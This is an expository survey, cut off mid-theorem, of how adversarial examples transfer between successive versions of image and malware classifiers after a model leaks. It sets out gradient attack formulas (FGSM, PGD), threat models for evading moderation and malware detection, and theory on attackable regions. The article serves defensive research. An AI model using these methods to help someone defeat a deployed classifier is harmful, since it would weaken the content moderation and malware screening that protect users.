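# Transfer of adversarial examples between model versions, and how attacks built on several models are measured

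## Adversarial examples and the leaked-model problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda with faint noise added looks the same to a person, but an image classifier labels it a gibbon. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also found that an input made to fool one network often fooled another they had trained separately, a property researchers call transfer.

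Transfer is useful to an attacker who cannot inspect the model under attack. When a company replaces a model, attackers sometimes have the old version, either because it was stolen or because the company published it. They can compute adversarial examples on the old version and then try them on the new one. The replacement gives more protection against this attack when fewer of those examples still work.

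### Classifiers, losses and budgets

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A neural network computes a score, called a logit, for every label. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities, and the classifier returns the label with the largest number. The logits depend on the network's parameters $\theta$, the weights that training adjusts.

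A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network does on $x$ when the correct label is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $y$. It is near zero when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls to zero. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on fixed data. An attack uses the same software to compute gradients, but it keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to raise the loss.

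Formally, take an input that the model classifies correctly, $f(x) = y$. An adversarial example is a nearby input $x' = x + \delta$ with

$$f(x + \delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon .$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a given wrong label. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) fixed the set of allowed perturbations and looked for the one that gives the highest loss.

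The two formulations suit different purposes. The smallest perturbation that fools a model moves the input only just across the model's decision boundary. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) point out in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* that a defender can defeat such an input by moving the decision threshold a little, so an attacker does better to use the allowed distance to find an input that the model misclassifies with high confidence. Retraining also moves the boundary, so an attacker who wants to fool the next version has the same reason to use the full distance.

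The size of $\delta$ depends on the norm used to measure it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the three in common use. The $L_0$ norm counts the pixels that changed. The $L_2$ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If the attacker shifts every number by 0.03, the image looks untouched, and the change has an $L_\infty$ size of 0.03, an $L_2$ size of about 1.66 and an $L_0$ size of 1,024, the total number of pixels. If the attacker instead turns one pixel from black to white, leaving a visible dot, the $L_2$ size is almost the same, about 1.73, but the $L_\infty$ and $L_0$ sizes are both 1.

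Carlini and Wagner add that no norm matches human perception exactly. In some applications, perception doesn't matter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) study files, and they count a changed file as malicious if it still does harm, whatever it looks like. They nevertheless count changed bytes to gauge how hard the attack is and to compare defences.

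Most work on transfer between image classifiers uses $L_\infty$, but with quite different budgets. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) allows 16/255, about 0.06, which it calls common practice. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) allows 0.03 for small photographs of objects, 0.05 for skin lesions and 0.25 for faces. A budget of 0.25 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to a quarter of its full range, which is hard to call imperceptible. Success rates at different budgets are therefore not comparable.

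An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns the wrong label $t$ that the attacker chose. The choice of $t$ affects the difficulty, since a model may confuse a cat with a dog much more easily than with a lorry. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one picked at random. Real attackers often need a specific label. A random error would do little for the two groups Ding and colleagues mention: physicians who misdiagnose patients for money, whose diagnoses insurers check with image classifiers, and users who want to get a prohibited picture past a moderation system.

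### The one-step attack and projected gradient descent

The simplest gradient attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who called it the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attacker runs the model on $x$, computes the loss for the correct label, and backpropagates to get the gradient $\nabla_x L$. The gradient has one entry for each pixel value, equal to the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function reduces each entry to $+1$ or $-1$. The attacker multiplies these signs by $\varepsilon$ to get a step that uses the full $L_\infty$ budget on every pixel, then adds the step to the image and clips any value that falls outside the range from 0 to 1.

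Goodfellow and colleagues derived the rule from a linear model. If a score is the weighted sum $w \cdot x$, a perturbation changes it by $w \cdot \delta$. Within an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, this change is largest when each $\delta_j$ is $\varepsilon$ times the sign of $w_j$. The change is then $\varepsilon n \bar{w}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $\bar{w}$ is the average absolute value of the weights. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight of 0.05 and a budget of 0.03, the score moves by about 4.6. No pixel moves by more than 3% of its range, but the small changes add up because they all change the score in the same direction. Although a neural network is not linear, its loss is roughly linear close to $x$, with the gradient in place of $w$.

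For a targeted attack the loss refers to the chosen class and the sign flips:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big).$$

The attacker now changes the input to reduce the loss for label $t$, and so raise the probability the model gives to $t$. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this as one step of gradient descent to find the input within the budget that has the smallest loss for $t$.

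One large step relies on the loss staying roughly linear across the whole distance $\varepsilon$, and often it bends. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\Big( x_k + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y)\big) \Big).$$

The attacker starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget around it. At each step $k$, they compute the gradient at the current point $x_k$ and move every pixel by the step size $\alpha$, which is smaller than $\varepsilon$. The operator $\Pi$ then projects the result back into the allowed region. For an $L_\infty$ budget, this only requires clipping any pixel that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. After a set number of steps, the attacker keeps the last point. A targeted PGD attack replaces $y$ with $t$ and the plus sign with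 a minus.

(Mądry and colleagues print the formula with the gradient taken at $x$ throughout. Wang and colleagues write it at the current point, which is how the procedure has to work, since otherwise every step would repeat the first.)

In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues use a step of 1.6/255, a tenth of the budget, with 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. Ten such steps from the original image cannot leave the allowed region, so the projection matters only in the targeted runs. Mądry and colleagues also restart PGD from many random points to check that it does not get stuck at a poor solution. They conjecture that no other attack using only gradients will find much better solutions. The conjecture applies to the model that supplies the gradients, and a high loss on that model does not guarantee a high loss on a different one.

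### What the attacker can see

Both formulas use $\nabla_x L$. To compute it, the attacker must know the model's architecture and parameters, which is called white-box access. An attacker without this access has two options.

In a query-based attack, the attacker sends inputs to the deployed model and uses its outputs to adjust the next ones. Wang and colleagues distinguish score-based attacks, which use the model's numerical outputs, from decision-based attacks, which use only the label. The model's owner can watch or limit the queries in both kinds of attack.

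In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a source model, which they can inspect, and then uses them against a target model, which they want to fool. Many papers call the source model a surrogate and the target model a victim. The target model is unrelated to the target class of a targeted attack. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a transfer as an input that fools the target model given that it fooled the source model, so inputs that failed on the source model are excluded from the count.

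An attacker can train a source model on their own data, but according to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), they then depend somewhat on luck. They can also query the target and train a model to mimic its answers, which takes more effort but can give them a better source. Biggio and colleagues analyse a similar attacker, who knows what kind of classifier the target is, collects data from the same distribution and, where possible, labels it with the target's outputs. Mixed attacks of this sort use queries to build the source model, then transfer adversarial examples from it to the target.

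A leaked earlier version of a model gives attackers a far better starting point than most could build themselves, because the owner trained both versions for the same task, usually on much the same data.

### Repeated leaks

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post-breach Recovery* what an owner should do after a model leaks. Attackers can reach a model through unpatched software, by phishing employees, or through hardware side channels, and Ding and colleagues add insiders. An attacker who obtains the parameters has white-box access, and Shan and colleagues argue that no existing defence then gives enough protection.

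Collecting new data to train a replacement for a leaked model is often impractical. One public collection of 10,015 skin lesion images took 20 years to assemble at two sites, in Austria and Australia. Training data for content moderation can include images of child abuse, which few people are legally allowed or willing to handle. Ding and colleagues therefore ask what a model's owner can do with the existing training set.

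A model's owner deploys version 1, and an attacker obtains it. The owner notices and replaces it with version 2. The attacker does not have the parameters of version 2, so they compute adversarial examples on version 1 and send those to version 2. Later version 2 also leaks, and the owner replaces it with version 3. The attacker now has two models and can use an ensemble attack, which searches for a single perturbation that fools both. In general, the attacker of version $i+1$ has white-box access to versions 1 to $i$. Ding and colleagues use the term "compound transferability" for the success of attacks built from all of these versions.

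The analysis covers two attack strategies. In the first, the attacker submits any input that fools at least one earlier version of the model. In the second, a more cautious attacker submits only inputs that fool every earlier version. This leaves fewer inputs to submit, but fewer of them fail against the live service.

The two papers differ slightly on what else the attacker has. Ding and colleagues assume the attacker knows nothing about the replacement model. Shan and colleagues allow a limited number of queries to it, plus a small dataset from the same distribution as the training data (10% of the original set in their experiments). This second attacker is more realistic, since anyone who can send an attack to a service can presumably send it a few test inputs first.

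The owner is at a disadvantage because the attacker's collection of leaked models only grows, while every new version has to do the same job as well as before. The owner also doesn't know in advance how many versions the service will need, or when. Ding and colleagues stress that this setting differs from earlier work on ensembles of diverse models, which fixes the number of models before training and assumes an attacker who knows all of them or none.

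The arrangement depends on the owner noticing each leak. Otherwise, the leaked version stays in service, and the attacker can compute examples directly on the live model without needing them to transfer. Ding and colleagues defend the assumption by citing intrusion detection, file access logs, and forensic methods that trace bad outcomes back to the model that caused them. This seems reasonable for a server break-in. It is weaker for a model copied through a hardware side channel, which may not leave an entry in any file log, and forensic tracing works only after attacks have begun to succeed.

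### Published models with a private variant

Shan and colleagues also assume that an attacker cannot easily get a closely similar model elsewhere. This assumption fails when the owner publishes the model, as Google did with Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type from three 512-byte blocks at its beginning, middle and end. Gmail uses Magika, alongside other tools, to route attachments to specialised malware scanners, so a file that Magika misidentifies may go to a scanner meant for other kinds of malware.

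When Nasr and colleagues began their study, the public Magika model and the one in Gmail had the same parameters. They checked this by sending samples through Gmail, with permission, and comparing its behaviour with the public copy's. Anyone who downloaded Magika therefore had white-box access to the production model without stealing anything. Google later deployed a defended version that depends on a small set of secrets, much as encryption depends on a secret key. Attackers could then only query the defended model or transfer adversarial examples to it from another model, and the public model was an obvious source.

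This case has the same structure as a single leak, except that Google knows exactly what attackers have and how long they have had it, so it doesn't need to detect a leak.

### How two versions can differ

Owners also replace models for reasons unrelated to security, such as new data or better training methods, and the replacement may differ from the old version in several ways:

- The random seed sets the network's initial weights, and two training runs with different seeds end with different parameters even on identical data.
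- The order of the data can change, since training works through the examples in small batches.
- The training data can change. Szegedy and colleagues went as far as splitting a set of handwritten digits into two halves of 30,000 with no image in common. Ding and colleagues keep the original data and add artificial images that the owner keeps secret.
- The architecture can change, meaning the number, size and type of the layers. Ding and colleagues note that for a difficult task only a few architectures perform well, so an owner who changes architecture after every leak will soon run out.
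- Preprocessing covers whatever happens to an input before it reaches the network, such as resizing or cropping. The attacker perturbs the raw input, so the perturbation has to survive these steps.
- Fine-tuning starts from the old version's parameters and trains them further. If the old version leaked, the attacker holds the very point from which the new one set out.
- Compression makes a model smaller or cheaper to run. Engineers remove weights (pruning), store them with fewer bits (quantisation), or train a smaller network to reproduce the outputs of the large one (distillation).

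An upgrade usually combines several of these changes. Newer releases of Magika, for example, have both new parameters and a slightly different architecture, so comparing two such releases could not separate the effects of the two changes.

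## Why an example made on one model fools another

Two linear classifiers are enough to show the basic mechanism. Each computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and returns one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The decision boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero, and an input $x$ lies at a straight-line distance of $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|_2$ from it. The loss gradient of a linear model points at this boundary, so an attacker with an $L_2$ budget does best to move the input along the gradient.

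Suppose the attacker has model 1 and moves the input a distance $\varepsilon$ along that model's gradient. The input gets closer to model 1's boundary by the full $\varepsilon$. It gets closer to model 2's boundary by only $\varepsilon \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. If $d_2$ is the distance from the original input to model 2's boundary, the attack transfers when

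$$\varepsilon \cos\theta > d_2 .$$

For example, suppose the input is 0.5 from model 1's boundary and 0.6 from model 2's, with $\varepsilon = 1$. The step fools model 1 whatever the angle, but it fools model 2 only if $\cos\theta$ is above 0.6, an angle below about 53 degrees. With $\varepsilon = 2$, a cosine above 0.3 is enough. An attacker who stops as soon as model 1 fails has moved the input only 0.5, too little to reach model 2's boundary even if the gradients are identical.

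The order of the models matters too. An attack computed on model 2 needs a cosine above only 0.5, or an angle below 60 degrees, to fool model 1. At 55 degrees, attacks transfer from model 2 to model 1 but not back, so transferability has to be measured separately in each direction.

None of this explains why the angle should be small. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically around 0.02 in absolute value. At that cosine, the attacker in the example would need a budget of around 30, more than half the change of 55 needed to turn a whole image of that size from black to white. If small perturbations transfer, something in the training must have aligned the gradients.

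### From linear models to networks

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, extend this reasoning to other classifiers by treating the target's loss as linear near the input. Write $\hat g$ for the source model's loss gradient at $x$ and $g$ for the target's. The best $L_2$ attack on the source is then $\delta = \varepsilon \hat g / \|\hat g\|_2$, and it raises the target's loss by approximately

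$$\delta \cdot g = \varepsilon \, \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \varepsilon \, S \, R, \qquad S = \|g\|_2, \qquad R = \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|_2 \, \|g\|_2}.$$

$S$ is the size of the target's gradient. If it is large, a small change to the input raises the loss a lot, whichever source the attacker used. $R$ is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the source's gradient and the target's. A white-box attacker has $R = 1$ and gains $\varepsilon S$, so $R$ is the fraction of the white-box gain that a transferred attack achieves.

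For an $L_\infty$ budget, the attack uses only the signs of $\hat g$, so its success depends on how often the two gradients agree in sign, weighted by the size of the target's entries. If they agree on entries that make up 80% of the target's total absolute gradient, the agreeing pixels contribute 80% of the white-box gain and the others subtract 20%, which leaves 60% of the white-box gain.

The third factor is the variability of the source's loss surface. Demontis and colleagues define it as the variance of the source's loss at a given point when the source is retrained on different samples from the same distribution:

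$$V = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\hat L^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_D\big[\hat L\big]^2 .$$

Here $\hat L$ is the source's loss at that point and the average runs over training sets $D$. $V$ does not appear in the product $\varepsilon S R$. It affects how well an attack of many steps works, because such an attack climbs the source's loss until it reaches a peak. If the surface is irregular, the peak may exist only for that particular training set, and a target trained on other data may have no peak there. (Averaging over several source models also smooths out such peaks.)

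Demontis and colleagues tested the three factors on images of handwritten eights and nines from MNIST. They trained targets on 5,900 images and sources on a different 5,900, without sending the targets any queries, and repeated the experiment ten times. They used six kinds of classifier, including support vector machines, random forests and small neural networks, and trained a simple and a complex version of each. For most kinds, the simple version had a stronger penalty on large weights.

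Simple models were harder to fool as targets, and attacks built on them transferred better. They had smaller gradients and less variable loss surfaces than complex models of the same kind. Their attacks transferred about as well when the researchers trained the models on only a fifth of the source data. Gradient alignment also correlated with the ratio of the error from a transferred attack to the error from a white-box attack on the same target. The main findings held for Android malware, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to a program but remove none.

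These comparisons of $S$ and $V$ are valid only between models of the same kind. The complex logistic regression model had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to fool. The networks were also tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 50 units for the digits, so the advice to attack from a simple source model may not apply to large image classifiers.

The owner of two model versions can compute $R$ before deploying the replacement, without running any attacks, but an outside attacker can't. The result describes only the area near the unmodified input, though, and a large perturbation may reach a region where the gradients point in different directions.

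### How far apart the boundaries are

A more direct approach is to measure where the boundaries lie. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, did this by starting at a test input and moving along a straight line in steps of 0.05 until the model's label changed. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the distance to the boundary of model $f$ is

$$D_v(f, x) = \min\{\, t > 0 : f(x + t v) \neq f(x) \,\},$$

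and the distance between two models' boundaries is $|D_v(f_1, x) - D_v(f_2, x)|$, measured along the same line. In the linear example with a cosine of 0.8, the line along model 1's gradient crosses its boundary at 0.5 and model 2's at $0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75$, so the boundaries are 0.25 apart.

Tramèr and colleagues measured distances along three lines from each input: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test input of another class, and towards a random input that the model puts in another class. They compared logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST and on Android malware. For most pairs of models, the two models' decision boundaries were closer to each other than the input was to either, along all three lines. The boundaries are therefore similar in many directions besides those an attacker would choose. The gaps between boundaries were much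 larger for attacks computed on the support vector machine, which the researchers attributed to how their implementation handled multiple classes.

For two neural networks trained on MNIST, the mean distance from an input to the source model's decision boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the mean distance between the two models' boundaries was 0.32. A perturbation of about 1.96 therefore crosses both boundaries on average, and is only a fifth larger than fooling the source model alone requires.

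The researchers also tried a target that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns to correctly classify adversarial examples computed during training. The gap between the boundaries grew to 0.63, which brought the total to 2.27. Their attack used perturbations of norm 5, more than twice that total. They concluded that this kind of adversarial training had barely moved the boundary and had mainly made the gradients less useful to a white-box attacker.

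A norm of 5 is large, since spreading it evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit changes each pixel by 0.18 of its full range. The totals are sums of averages, so they don't guarantee transfer for any single input, and an attacker limited to a norm of 2 would fail on many inputs. The result for adversarial training is from 2017, and later versions of the method move the boundary much further, as the comparison of robust models below indicates.

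Tramèr and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions lead to a misclassification, which bears on the size of the region where attacks succeed.

### Features that predict well and break easily

The two models may have nearby boundaries and aligned gradients because they learn the same patterns from the data. Tramèr and colleagues found support for this with an attack that uses no source model. They computed the average image of each class for MNIST threes and sevens, then shifted every test image by a norm of 4 in the direction from its own class average to the other.

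People could still read the digits easily, though some images showed a faint trace of the other digit. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected neural network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network, the type most common in image recognition. Guessing would score about 50%. These very different models had a partly shared weakness because they were trained on the same data.

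Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a more general account. They define a feature as any function $h$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \, h(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0 .$$

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each input:

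$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} y \, h(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0 .$$

Many features predict the label on ordinary images, but a perturbation too small for people to notice can make them predict the wrong one. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a network from using such features. On this account, two networks trained on the same kind of data learn many of the same fragile features, and a perturbation that changes what those features predict fools both networks.

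To test whether fragile features predict anything, the researchers built a training set in which every label would look wrong to people. For each training image, they chose another class, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and stored it under the new label. A picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labeled a cat, though it still looked like a dog.

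A new network trained on these images was 63.3% accurate on ordinary, correctly labelled test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Normal training gives 95.3% and guessing gives 10%. The researchers had chosen the new labels at random, so a few visible features might still have helped a little. In a stricter version, they gave all the images of a class the same wrong label, so that visible features pointed consistently to the wrong class. A network trained on this version still scored 43.7% on the test images, whereas one that relied on what people can see would have scored close to zero.

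A further experiment links this account to transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a strictly relabelled set built with ResNet-50, a common image network. The architectures that learned most from this set were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled most often by adversarial examples made on ResNet-50. Five architectures are a small sample and the evidence is a correlation, but the account predicts this result.

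Fragile features explain only some adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples that Preetum Nakkiran built not to transfer, and a network trained on those learned nothing useful. Some adversarial examples must therefore come from peculiarities of one model. A rival account, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), attributes adversarial examples to superposition, where a network represents more features than its internal representation has dimensions.

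If shared features are a large part of the cause, retraining on the same data won't remove them. The new network will learn the same features, and anyone who has the old version already knows how to disturb them.

### Accurate models that don't share attacks

Two models can both be accurate and fragile without sharing their adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues built such a case. They began by training a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pairs of pixels, to tell MNIST threes from sevens. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of one-step attacks with a norm of 4 transferred between them.

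They then changed two pixels at the centre of every image so that the two had opposite signs in threes and the same sign in sevens. The product of the two pixels therefore identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can learn this product directly, but a linear model can't use it, since neither pixel alone indicates the digit.

Both models were still easy to fool, but with different perturbations. Flipping the sign of the two central pixels fooled the quadratic model but did not affect the linear one. A standard one-step attack on the linear model had no effect on the quadratic one. In terms of the linear example, the quadratic model's gradient lies mostly along two pixels that the linear model ignores, so the cosine between the two models' gradients is near zero.

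Transfer therefore results from what the models have learned, and fragility alone doesn't guarantee it. This may not reassure a model's owner much, because the researchers planted the artefact by hand and left open whether any real dataset has one like it. The two models also belonged to different classes, whereas successive versions of a product usually have similar architectures. An attacker who had both models could fool both by adding the two perturbations together.

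In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the same question for models in the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose loss is within a small tolerance of the best one's. They propose that an owner whose model comes under attack should switch to another model in the set.

For linear models without the constant $b$, they prove how much such a switch helps. Let $\hat w$ be the weights of the attacked model, let $w$ be those of the replacement, and let $\phi$ be a loss that falls as the margin $y\,(w \cdot x)$ grows. When an attacker perturbs all $n$ inputs against $\hat w$ with an $L_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the replacement's average loss is

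$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi\big( y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) - \varepsilon \, \|w\|_2 \cos\theta \big),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\hat w$. The attack reduces every margin by the same amount, and that amount depends on the angle. With the exponential loss $\phi(m) = e^{-m}$ and weights of length 1, the attack multiplies the replacement's loss by $e^{\varepsilon \cos\theta}$. At a budget of 1, this is a factor of about 2.5 for a cosine of 0.9 and 1.35 for a cosine of 0.3.

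The theorem holds for any two linear models. Near-equal accuracy matters because an owner would only switch to a model that performs about as well. Hsu and colleagues warn that some differences between such models do not protect against the attack. If the replacement's boundary is parallel to the old one, the cosine is still 1 and the attack works in the same direction as before.

They also show that, for classifiers of any kind, the error rates of two models on attacked inputs can differ by no more than the share of those inputs on which the models disagree. If a replacement gives the same label as the old version on 90% of the attacked inputs, it can be at most 10 percentage points more accurate on them. In experiments with small decision trees, trees whose predictions on ordinary data differed more from those of the best tree also tended to resist attacks on that tree better.

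However, when models are very accurate, their disagreement on ordinary data is a limited guide to their behavior on adversarial inputs. Two models that are each 98% accurate can disagree on at most 4% of ordinary inputs, since at least one must be wrong whenever they disagree. The linear and quadratic models show how much such a pair can still differ on adversarial inputs.

### Whether robust models make better sources

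An owner worried about attacks may deploy an adversarially trained model, and that model may also leak. Two recent studies seem to disagree on whether the leaked model would give attackers a better source of transferable adversarial examples.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, conclude that it would. They used four small image networks to attack eight larger ones, with a standard and an adversarially trained version of each. The attack images came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks across 181 models and conclude that attackers do best when the source and target are either both defended or both undefended.

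The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points. The figures at a budget of 16/255 are calculated from the accuracies that Awad and colleagues report. The other figures come from Fenaux and colleagues, and the robust source for these is their mid-ranked defended model.

| Source and target | ImageNet, 16/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard source, standard target | 45.4 | 33.2 | 71.4 |
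| Robust source, standard target | 51.7 | 8.2 | 20.9 |
| Standard source, robust target | 16.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Robust source, robust target | 51.2 | 4.2 | 9.0 |

The studies agree that robust sources do several times more damage than standard ones against robust targets. They disagree about standard targets, where Awad and colleagues find robust sources slightly better and Fenaux and colleagues find them far worse.

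Awad and colleagues trained their robust models against perturbations of 2/255 and then attacked with 16/255, eight times as much. Fenaux and colleagues took their defended models from RobustBench, a public benchmark, and attacked with the same perturbation budgets that the benchmark uses to test them. Awad and colleagues used a single attack and compared each standard source with a robust version of the same architecture. Fenaux and colleagues used different networks as their defended and undefended sources, so architecture may account for some of the gap.

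The budget seems the most likely explanation. At 16/255, an attack almost certainly fools the robust source, since a white-box attack of 5/255 reduced one of the robust sources that Awad and colleagues used to 8% accuracy. At 4/255, a model built to withstand perturbations of that size will resist many of them. Both studies count every input, including those that never fooled the source, so their results don't distinguish a failed attack on the source from a failure to transfer. Neither study varied the budget alone, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

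One of the nine attacks continues to train the source at a high learning rate before computing any adversarial examples, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this removes the source's robustness. With that attack, examples made on the most robust CIFAR-10 source lowered the accuracy of undefended targets by 89.5 points, almost as much as examples made on an undefended source. Robustness, more than architecture, therefore seems to have limited the other attacks.

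The closely related pairs in the data from Awad and colleagues are more relevant to successive versions of one model than the averages are. Adversarial examples made on a standard DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of the larger, also standard, DenseNet201 to 8.5%, compared with 12.0% for examples made on a robust DenseNet121. The standard source was also more effective within the EfficientNet family and between two vision transformers, but not between two generations of MobileNet. A leaked standard model can therefore be a very good source for attacks on a standard replacement of similar design.

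Replacing a leaked standard model with a robust one helps, according to both studies' figures, but the owner gets that benefit only once. If the robust version also leaks, the attacker can use it against the next robust version. In the table, using a robust source instead of a standard one raises the loss of accuracy from 16.2 to 51.2 points at the largest budget and from 1.7 to 4.2 points at the smallest.

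## Attackable regions and the definition of compound transferability

Gradients and boundary distances describe what happens near a single input. Comparing all the inputs on which each version makes errors helps show how much of one version's weakness carries over to the next. Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial examples occur in large, contiguous regions, and described an attack as transferring when the regions of two models intersect. Ding and colleagues turned this description into a definition and extended it to an attacker who holds several versions.

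### The definitions

The definition is for a task with two labels, $+$ and $-$, where the attacker wants the label $+$. Let $\mathcal{X}_-$ be the set of inputs whose correct label is $-$. The attackable region of version $i$, written $M_i$, is

$$AR_i = \{\, x \in \mathcal{X}_- : M_i(x) = + \,\}.$$

In a moderation system where $+$ means "permitted", $AR_i$ contains every prohibited picture that version $i$ permits. The region excludes permitted pictures that the version wrongly blocks, because this attacker gains nothing from them. With more than two labels, the region for the attacker's label is the union of the regions for each of the other labels, which Ding and colleagues say is hard to work out analytically.

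Let $S$ be the area of a region. The directional transferability from version 1 to version 2 is the share of version 1's attackable region that also belongs to version 2's:

$$AT(M_1 \to M_2) = \frac{S(AR_1 \cap AR_2)}{S(AR_1)} .$$

The score is the area of the overlap divided by the area of the source version's attackable region, so it depends on the direction of transfer. If version 1's region has an area of 10, version 2's has an area of 40, and they overlap in an area of 8, the score is 0.8 from version 1 to version 2 and 0.2 from version 2 to version 1.

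For an attacker who holds versions 1 to $i-1$, let $U = AR_1 \cup \dots \cup AR_{i-1}$ be the set of inputs that fool at least one of them. The compound transferability to version $i$ is

$$AT(\{M_1, \dots, M_{i-1}\} \to M_i) = \frac{S(AR_i \cap U)}{S(U)} .$$

This is the chance that a point picked at random from $U$ also fools version $i$. For a cautious attacker, the intersection of the earlier regions would have to replace $U$.

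These regions are defined without a perturbation budget, so an input belongs to $AR_i$ if the model mislabels it, however far it lies from any input the attacker could start with. Ding and colleagues describe the region as containing every attack available to an adversary with unlimited perturbations and computing power. A real attacker can reach only the part of the region within $\varepsilon$ of an input they have.

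### How one training point sets the boundary

Ding and colleagues work out these ratios for inputs with only two coordinates, $(x, y)$, where $|y| \leq y_{\lim}$. The correct label is $+$ when $x \geq \delta$ and $-$ when $x \leq -\delta$. In the narrow band between, the labels swap, so the correct label is $+$ when $-\delta < x < 0$ and $-$ when $0 \leq x < \delta$. Because of the swap, no straight line classifies every input correctly.

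The training data come from two discs of radius 1, a positive one centred at $(c, 0)$ and a negative one centred at $(-c, 0)$, with $c$ much larger than $\delta$. Any line that passes between the discs classifies the training data perfectly, so an owner who tests on similar data will see no difference between two versions. The versions differ only in the empty space between the discs.

Each version is a linear support vector machine, whose boundary is the separating line with the widest margin. This line cuts the shortest segment between the convex hulls of the two classes in half at a right angle. The convex hull of a class is the smallest convex shape that contains all its points. For the two discs, the segment runs along the $x$-axis from $1-c$ to $c-1$, so the boundary is the vertical line $x = 0$.

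Now the owner adds one training point $h = (v, w)$ with the label $+$. Ding and colleagues prove that $h$ determines the boundary whenever $|v| < c - 1$ and $|w| \leq y_{\lim}$. The positive hull stretches to include $h$, and because $h$ lies to the left of the positive disc, part of the hull is closer to the negative disc than before. This moves the shortest segment and therefore the boundary.

For example, if $c = 100$ and $h = (0, 30)$, the closest positive point to the negative disc is now $h$. The new boundary has a slope of $-3.3$ and crosses the $x$-axis at about $-45$ instead of 0. The number of training points in the discs doesn't matter, because only the closest points determine a support vector machine's boundary. A neural network is less sensitive to any single example.

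A support vector machine also has only one solution for a given training set, so changing the random seed or the order of the data does not change the model. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that such changes are unlikely to separate neural networks either. That inference is weak because a network can reach many solutions on the same data. Only experiments on networks can settle the question.

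### When two versions share no attackable region

According to their second theorem, directional transferability is zero when the two boundaries slope in opposite directions and cross at an $x$-coordinate greater than $\delta$.

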